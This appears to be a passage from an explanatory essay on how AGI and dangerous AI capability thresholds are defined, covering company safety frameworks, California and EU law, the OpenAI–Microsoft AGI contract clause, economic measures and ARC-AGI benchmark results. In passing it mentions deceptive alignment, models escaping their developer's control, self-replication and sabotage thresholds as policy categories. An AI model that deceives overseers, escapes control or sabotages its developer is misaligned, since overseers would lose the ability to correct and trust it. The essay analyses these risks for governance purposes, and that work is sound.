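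Anthropic has relaxed some thresholds because it came to think they were too low. Its first policy required stronger protection for a model that could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not justify the extra protection, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. The same revision added a threshold for AI research.

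Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a bigger retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to follow the recommendations if other companies didn't. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

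Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, preferred honesty about these limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

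Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework over time. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims behind good behaviour. In April 2026 the company introduced another kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

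### The same risks in law

Lawmakers have since written their own definitions, and they set the bar in different places.

| Source | Term | How bad it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Extreme risk | Tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe social and political disruption |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
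| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | Harms such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A significant effect on the EU market, through a model's reach or its harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |

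SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also counts the harm only if it comes from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks: the same kinds of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

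If an unsupervised AI agent destroyed $5 billion worth of property in a cyberattack and injured nobody, Californian law would class this as catastrophic, but it would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Companies deal with such differences by writing separate documents for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), presented in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices match the Californian and European requirements. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier.

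Both sets of rules still leave developers to write the detailed levels. They mainly require developers to explain those levels and be accountable to someone for following them.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

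OpenAI could classify Astra and start strengthening safeguards before release without first choosing among the definitions of AGI. Neither step depended on whether Astra can write a poem, make coffee or learn an unfamiliar game. If the company had tied its precautions to AGI, people would probably still be arguing about whether they applied.

The Critical designation did not prevent the release, which began two days later. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's 2023 rules would have stopped it. Under those rules, the company judged a model's risk after applying safeguards, so the decision would have depended on how well OpenAI thought its safeguards worked.

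A model can reach one threshold in a domain without reaching another. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, as reaching the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic first applied the relevant protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although it had not proved that it had.

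Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a different kind of attacker, a team that has millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes and is trying to make a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people in the world.

A model that explains standard methods might be very useful to a beginner but useless to an expert team. Another model might give the team a crucial idea that a beginner couldn't use. The thresholds for helping beginners and experts therefore involve different kinds of help, not just different amounts, and Anthropic has to test for them separately.

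### Abilities that combine

Testing abilities separately can also miss danger that comes from combining them. Suppose an attack requires a group to obtain a restricted material, get past a security system and make a device work. If the stages are independent and the group has a 10% chance at each, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 30%, it succeeds 2.7% of the time. Each test would show a threefold improvement, but the whole attack would be 27 times as likely to succeed.

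Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to involve combinations of capabilities, and noted that people or other AI systems could supply any that one model lacked. The Hugging Face break-in was such a case.

Companies partly address risks that span several thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage combines access to sensitive systems with independent action and subterfuge, and its regular Risk Reports must include an overall assessment of risk. Google DeepMind has merged its work on misaligned AI with its work on AI research. These measures are better suited to an AI that acts against its own developer than to a criminal who uses one model for a little help with many different tasks.

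### Developers judging themselves

A company also has an interest in finding that its product is safe, and even honest staff can test badly. Anthropic's (2026) list of past policy revisions includes a 2024 admission that some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Researchers discovered how much step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3 only when the model was already many months old, so a weak result may mean that nobody has yet found the right way to prompt the model.

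Whether a company has reached a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 the company explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI itself improves, which is much harder to achieve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, published that November. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (METR's range was 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic was therefore close to the threshold as it had explained it, and would have passed it easily if it had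 meant doubling productivity.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported on 9 November that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

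Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Assessing the company's research differs from the original idea of testing each model for a dangerous ability, since testing Mythos 5.2 alone could not show how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

Developers reply that they have to revise thresholds because nobody yet knows how to write good ones, and that they publish the changes. Anthropic also says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a company's case for safety is good enough. Its arrangement with METR partly met that ideal. METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it.

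On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay and called for a law requiring tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Under his proposal, regulators who found a model's risk unacceptable could stop a company from training it, using it internally or releasing it.

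## AGI defined by work and money

Safety teams could use capability thresholds without defining AGI. This was harder for OpenAI's lawyers because, from 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology under their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's employment test and far from Goertzel and Pennachin's description. Like Nilsson's test, it does not require learning. A large collection of narrow programs might meet it, since OpenAI wrote "systems" in the plural.

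Work is an attractive measure because governments already publish lists of occupations and what they pay, whereas nobody has ever calculated a person's universal intelligence score. But the wording is ambiguous. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one, and "most" could refer to a share of wages or a share of workers. If a firm has nine assistants who earn $20,000 each and one specialist who earns $300,000, an AI that can do only the specialist's job can do 62.5% of the firm's work measured by wages, but 10% measured by number of workers.

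The definition also changes as people repeat it. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". That version drops the requirement for high autonomy, leaves out physical work and lets the system qualify by matching humans rather than outperforming them. OpenAI has also varied its own definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work.

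Karnofsky argued in 2012 that AGI might be a tool that only gives advice. By 2016 he was helping to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", a definition that didn't depend on what kind of machine the AI was.

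An AI could meet his more detailed definition in several ways. It could do everything that human scientists do, without help, to develop the technology behind such a transition. It could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. It could also be much less general, such as AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, if its effects were large enough.

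Fixing the date was sensible because if someone updates the list of valuable work every year to show what people are still paid for, machines may never seem to do most of it. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, for example, and machines now do most of that work, but the farmers' descendants moved into other jobs.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that terms such as AGI and high-level machine intelligence imply that we should mostly worry about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. The term "transformative AI" avoids this assumption because, according to the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, it refers to a system's effect on the world and not to a specific capability. However, nobody can test a model for that effect before release. Some people have also weakened the term by applying it to changes about as large as those that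 electricity brought. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* clarifies that the organisation meant something of "extremely large magnitude", which could be very different from what others meant by a "4th industrial revolution".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoided the term "AGI" because he found it imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described "powerful AI", a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing. It would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what Amodei called a "country of geniuses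 in a datacenter".

Amodei sets a much higher standard of quality than the Charter does, because very little paid work requires the ability of a Nobel laureate. An AI could be better at bookkeeping, translation and call-centre work than almost anyone and still fall well short of Amodei's standard.

### Most tasks, most jobs, all jobs

People often run together four different bars when they say that AI can "do the work":

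- Most tasks: AI can do more than half of the separate things that people are paid to do.
- Most jobs: AI can do more than half of all jobs from start to finish, so that an employer needs nobody for the remaining bits.
- All jobs: no occupation is left that needs a person. This is full automation of labour, which surveyed experts have dated decades later than high-level machine intelligence.
- Economic transformation: the economy changes about as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, whatever share of the jobs AI does.

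AI could be able to do most tasks but take over only a minority of jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and for each task there is an independent 90% chance that AI can do it. AI can then do about 90% of all tasks, well over the threshold for "most tasks". But it can take over a job only if it can do all ten tasks, which is true of about 35% of jobs (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The other 65% still need a person for at least one task.

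| Chance that AI can do any one task | Share of ten-task jobs it can do whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 93.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A company could truthfully announce that its AI does 90% of the tasks in this economy even if most workers were still needed. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks removes the need for workers in about a third of jobs, and going from 90% to 99% removes it in more than half of all jobs.

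Real tasks are not independent, because the ones AI can't do tend to be concentrated in the same jobs. Nearly everything a cleaner does requires a body, for example, while hardly anything a translator does requires one. If AI could do 90% of all tasks and the rest were all in one-tenth of jobs, it could take over the other 90% of jobs entirely. If every job included one of the remaining tasks, it could not take over any job entirely. We can therefore learn very little about jobs from the share of tasks alone.

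AI could transform the economy before it can do most jobs, or long after. An AI that could only do research might discover cheap fusion power and cures for most diseases, which could transform the economy while nearly everyone kept the same job. If AI could do every job but cost ten times as much as human workers, employers would rarely use it. Amodei expected some delay even with powerful AI, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run, but he still thought it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

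### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI began as a non-profit but soon needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). In its announcement that July, OpenAI wrote of licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI if OpenAI achieved it.

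This made some sense given OpenAI's stated mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. A machine that could outperform people at most paid work might be worth more than every other business put together, and OpenAI did not want to sign it away in advance.

According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone had the power to decide when AGI had been achieved. Fortune describes this power as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

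By then, the companies had tied AGI to a profit figure. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. These described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the contract also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

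A commentator in Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* called this "patently ludicrous". He thought it favoured Microsoft, because a company that had never made a profit would need practically forever to qualify. But he had assumed that the $100 billion was an annual figure, when it was a total. The test was also whether OpenAI's systems could generate those profits, so the company might have tried to argue that it had met the test long before earning them.

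The profit test is absurd as a definition of intelligence. A company could pass by selling enough of a fairly dull product, and an AI that cured cancer would fail if it gave the cure away. The test looks more reasonable as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, so the test roughly meant that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay everything it owed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, set a goal of about the same size as the test's profit threshold.

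Despite the contract, the two sides disagreed about how close AGI was. During talks about changing it, OODA Loop relayed reports that OpenAI executives, including CEO Sam Altman, believed they would soon be able to declare AGI. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both men spoke dismissively of the term in public. The Decoder quotes Nadella in February 2025 calling a self-awarded AGI milestone "just nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman that August saying AGI was "not a super useful term".

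OpenAI and Microsoft still kept AGI in their contract. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. The companies also made less depend on such a declaration by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if those models were AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition had not changed.

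Two months later, the companies dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that there is no longer a panel to recognise AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it.

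| Period | Who would decide that OpenAI had AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Its commercial rights to the AGI |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue, and access to confidential research methods (which would end in 2030 anyway) |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

While the clause lasted, a loose definition of AGI helped OpenAI, while a strict one helped Microsoft keep its access for longer. OpenAI could have declared AGI early, kept its best models from Microsoft and looked for other partners on better terms, or at least threatened to. The panel mostly protected Microsoft from an early declaration, though it would also have made a declaration by OpenAI harder to dismiss. Under the 2026 agreement, OpenAI can sell through any cloud company and has a limit on what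 it pays. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but it can no longer lose its income over a dispute about what counts as AGI.

The term was useful in business beyond this contract. Brian Merchant, who investigated the business models of generative AI companies for the AI Now Institute, concluded that to understand them, one has to understand how AGI became their guiding idea. OpenAI has gradually made the idea less central. In March 2025 it stopped describing AGI as a sudden moment and called the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found more concerned with the present than the Charter. The principles still mention working with "other AGI efforts".

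### Revenue, adoption and output in 2026

AI companies now earn enough to make a money-based definition of AGI worth checking. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites a single source for its end-of-July figure, so both figures are uncertain. If both are right, the two companies together bring in about $135 billion a year.

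That is a very large amount for companies this young, but it is only around 0.1% of the world's economic output. Revenue understates the work that AI does, because customers buy it partly to save money. But if people worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year from their work, these two companies' systems could be doing half of that work only if each dollar customers spent on them replaced more than $200 of wages. AI may well save that much on some tasks, but hardly anyone would claim that it does so on average.

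OpenAI's investors could do well without AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake in the company was worth about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion return Microsoft had aimed for. This was a paper gain, based on what other investors would pay for OpenAI because of what they hoped its systems would do later.

Adoption is growing quickly from a low base. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) discuss the US Census Bureau's survey of whether firms use AI, in which the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures don't distinguish between a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot and a bank that has automated a department.

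Larger companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect, however small, on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

The gap between tasks and finished work is easiest to see in software, where AI should look best. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Much as in the invented economy of ten-task jobs, writing code became far quicker, but people still had to do the rest of the job.

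These figures rule out an economic transformation on Karnofsky's scale so far, and they make it very unlikely that AI is already doing most jobs. They are weaker evidence of whether it could. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by what systems can outperform people at, and an employer may have reasons not to use a system that would do better than its staff. For example, the law may require a doctor to sign a hospital's prescriptions, or a small firm may not want to pay to connect an agent to its twenty-year-old accounting software. Nilsson had already allowed for this by asking only whether machines had the potential to automate a job.

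History supports the objection too. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Judging electricity by factory output in 1900 would have badly underestimated its potential.

But people can use this argument to excuse almost any disappointing number, and it works poorly for software. Few laws stop people from publishing AI-written apps, and programmers are as willing as anyone to try new tools. Yet releases grew much less than coding did, probably in part because AI was worse at the other tasks, such as deciding what to build or making sure it works, which is a limit on ability. The flat downloads are weaker evidence of such a limit, because people have limited time for new apps,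 however good the apps are.

Adoption can also make AI look more capable than it is. A board that fears falling behind may buy agents before anyone knows whether they work. That would fit McKinsey's finding that more companies are scaling up agents without more of them seeing a difference in earnings.

New companies would be a better place to look for the limits of AI's ability, because they have no old software to connect or habits to break and can decide from scratch whom to hire. If they keep hiring people for a job that AI can supposedly do more cheaply, and no law or customer requires a person to do it, then AI probably can't do the whole job yet.

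## General intelligence as the ability to learn new things

Definitions of AGI based on work or money measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought this missed the most important thing about intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can achieve skill at almost any fixed task by building in the necessary knowledge or training on enough data. Deep Blue's engineers built in much of what it knew about chess. OpenAI relied on training for its system for the video game Dota 2, which practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat the world champions in 2019. Chollet pointed out that it could handle only 16 of the game's 100 or so characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it within days.

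In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet proposed that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system gains new skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knows and has seen. By this definition, a person who learns a new card game in ten minutes shows intelligence, but a program that wins the same game after the equivalent of centuries of practice may show very little.

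### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet turned this into a formula. Leaving out some weights and averages, the credit a system earns for learning one task is

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Priors are the parts of a solution that the system already contains before it starts, such as a chess program's library of openings.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A second copy of the same example adds nothing.
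- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training examples already explain. If the test only repeats those examples, the difficulty is zero.

Suppose two learners both reach 90% accuracy at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, the first after 10 examples and the second after 10,000. They would get the same mark on an exam. The first learner would be 1,000 times as efficient if neither knew anything relevant beforehand, every example was equally informative, and the test was equally difficult for both. But if the first learner's programmer had built in knowledge equivalent to another 9,990 examples, the two would be equally efficient. And if the second learner's 10,000 examples had included every mushroom in the test, it would get no credit, because it could have passed from memory.

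Yudkowsky had also made efficiency part of intelligence, but he divided by resources in general, whereas Chollet divided by information. A slow and expensive machine can therefore still score well on his measure if it needs few examples. Chollet defined his terms by the lengths of programs, much as Legg and Hutter defined complexity, and as with their measure, nobody can calculate the terms exactly for a real system.

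### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper also introduced a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, runs it and its successors.

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow, or to keep only the largest shape. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second one exactly. The next task uses a different rule. Chollet limited the knowledge a solver needs to things people grasp very early in life, such as simple counting and the fact that objects hold together. If all solvers start with this knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in score should mostly reflect how well each one learns.

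AI systems did poorly on the test for years. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in the first big public contest, in 2020, mostly searched through combinations of ready-made operations, and scores rose only gradually after that. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks when researchers asked it directly for the answers, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

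ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 because programs had solved too many of the old puzzles by brute-force search. The new puzzles kept the same format, but some combined several rules or used a rule that changed with the context. Solvers get two attempts at each puzzle, and at least two people had solved each one within that limit.

The best model scored about 3% in May 2025. Much of the early improvement came from what *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three tests, calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, fixes it and tries again. The team that won the 2025 contest got 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq got 54% at about $30 a puzzle by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop. This looks a lot like buying skill with computing power instead of data, but the price soon fell. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the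 next contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to her team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Both versions gave the solver all the information it needed at the start. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls what they measured "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games that don't tell the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work these out by trying actions and seeing what happens. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from an early preview. Each had eight to ten levels, and every new level introduced something unfamiliar.

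The games also let ARC Prize measure learning more directly. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's contest, the foundation measured how efficiently a player learns by the number of actions it needed, since a player who has worked out the rules wastes few moves. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

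| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model | About 3% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

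Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score comes from OpenAI's own table, and the two November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 0.50% is a rescored result from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in about 16 months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did the same in less than six months, if one accepts the higher of Astra's two scores.

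### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test.

The argument over harnesses began in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the games again with software that kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts of a long session. Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it gave every model the same setup, without special settings from any provider, to keep the comparison fair.

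When Astra was released, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, like a person who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long sessions. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

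On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

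ARC Prize is right to compare companies using the Standard harness, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also printed. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still eight times as high.

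The adapter may allow a fairer comparison between AI and people, because ARC Prize's human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize used adapter runs when it compared Astra's actions with those of the human players.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's top score depended on software unavailable to rival developers. That complaint became weaker in November, when Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 99.1% and 97.7%. ARC Prize's table does not show which harness was used, but these scores are in the range that adapters produce.

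The only newer Standard scores come from a small news site, so they warrant some caution. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. He gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. If these scores are right, the ranking depends on the harness, since OpenAI leads with adapters and Anthropic leads without them.

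### Learning, or practice at the format?

ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles and games hidden so that nobody can memorise the answers, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The version of o3 that scored so well in 2024 had trained on three-quarters of the public practice set. The rules allowed this, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

ARC Prize later found a more awkward sign that models had been trained on its puzzles. It gives the puzzles to language models as grids of digits and uses colours only in the version for people. Yet a Google model's reasoning referred to the digits by the correct colours, which its instructions didn't mention. ARC puzzles were almost certainly in its training data. The model may still have had to work out the rule of each new puzzle, but the test was meant to present unfamiliar kinds of problem, and this kind was already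 familiar to it.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not at first carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3, as they should have if they mainly showed a general ability to learn. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Even in November 2026, the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A strict test harness may explain some of this gap, but even if OpenAI's two settings tripled Inkling's score, as they did Sol's, it would still be below 8%.

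Astra's games are better evidence of learning. On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. It found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play with about as few actions as a person.

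Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move two coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added others to deal with combat and moving patrols as it met them. Nobody could have prepared those notes in advance, and a system that had only memorised moves would not need them.

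But counting actions measures only one of the two quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula, the experience Astra needed inside each game. It leaves out the prior knowledge Astra brought, which included a large part of everything people have written and perhaps a great deal of practice at games. The human players had priors too, from evolution, childhood and in many cases video games. Chollet tried to address this by choosing tasks that need little prior knowledge, but he could not prevent a developer from supplying more than the tasks need. So Astra probably learns new games very efficiently, given what it knows, but it is much less clear that it would rank above a person on Chollet's full measure.

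Prior knowledge can also help a much simpler program. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver that has no neural network but starts with some of the basic concepts behind ARC puzzles. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. Case and Danger supplied much of its knowledge of objects and shapes, so the solver did not have to learn it.

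Astra looks less efficient under definitions that include monetary cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's 99.9% run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. Muehlhauser and Salamon would have counted this expense against Astra, but Chollet's formula does not include cost.

### What a perfect score proves

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI's president was suggesting that Astra might come to be seen as the first AGI. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", but pointed out that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the real world often has neither.

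A low score on such a test is therefore more informative than a high one. An AI that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in minutes plainly lacks something they have, but an AI that can learn it may still lack something else. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is sensible, but nobody can ever be certain that an AI has met it, because someone might think of such a task later.

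The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit that standard. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than using known ones. Most people rarely have a genuinely new idea, so an AI could fail the test and still learn as well as they do.

### What may still be missing

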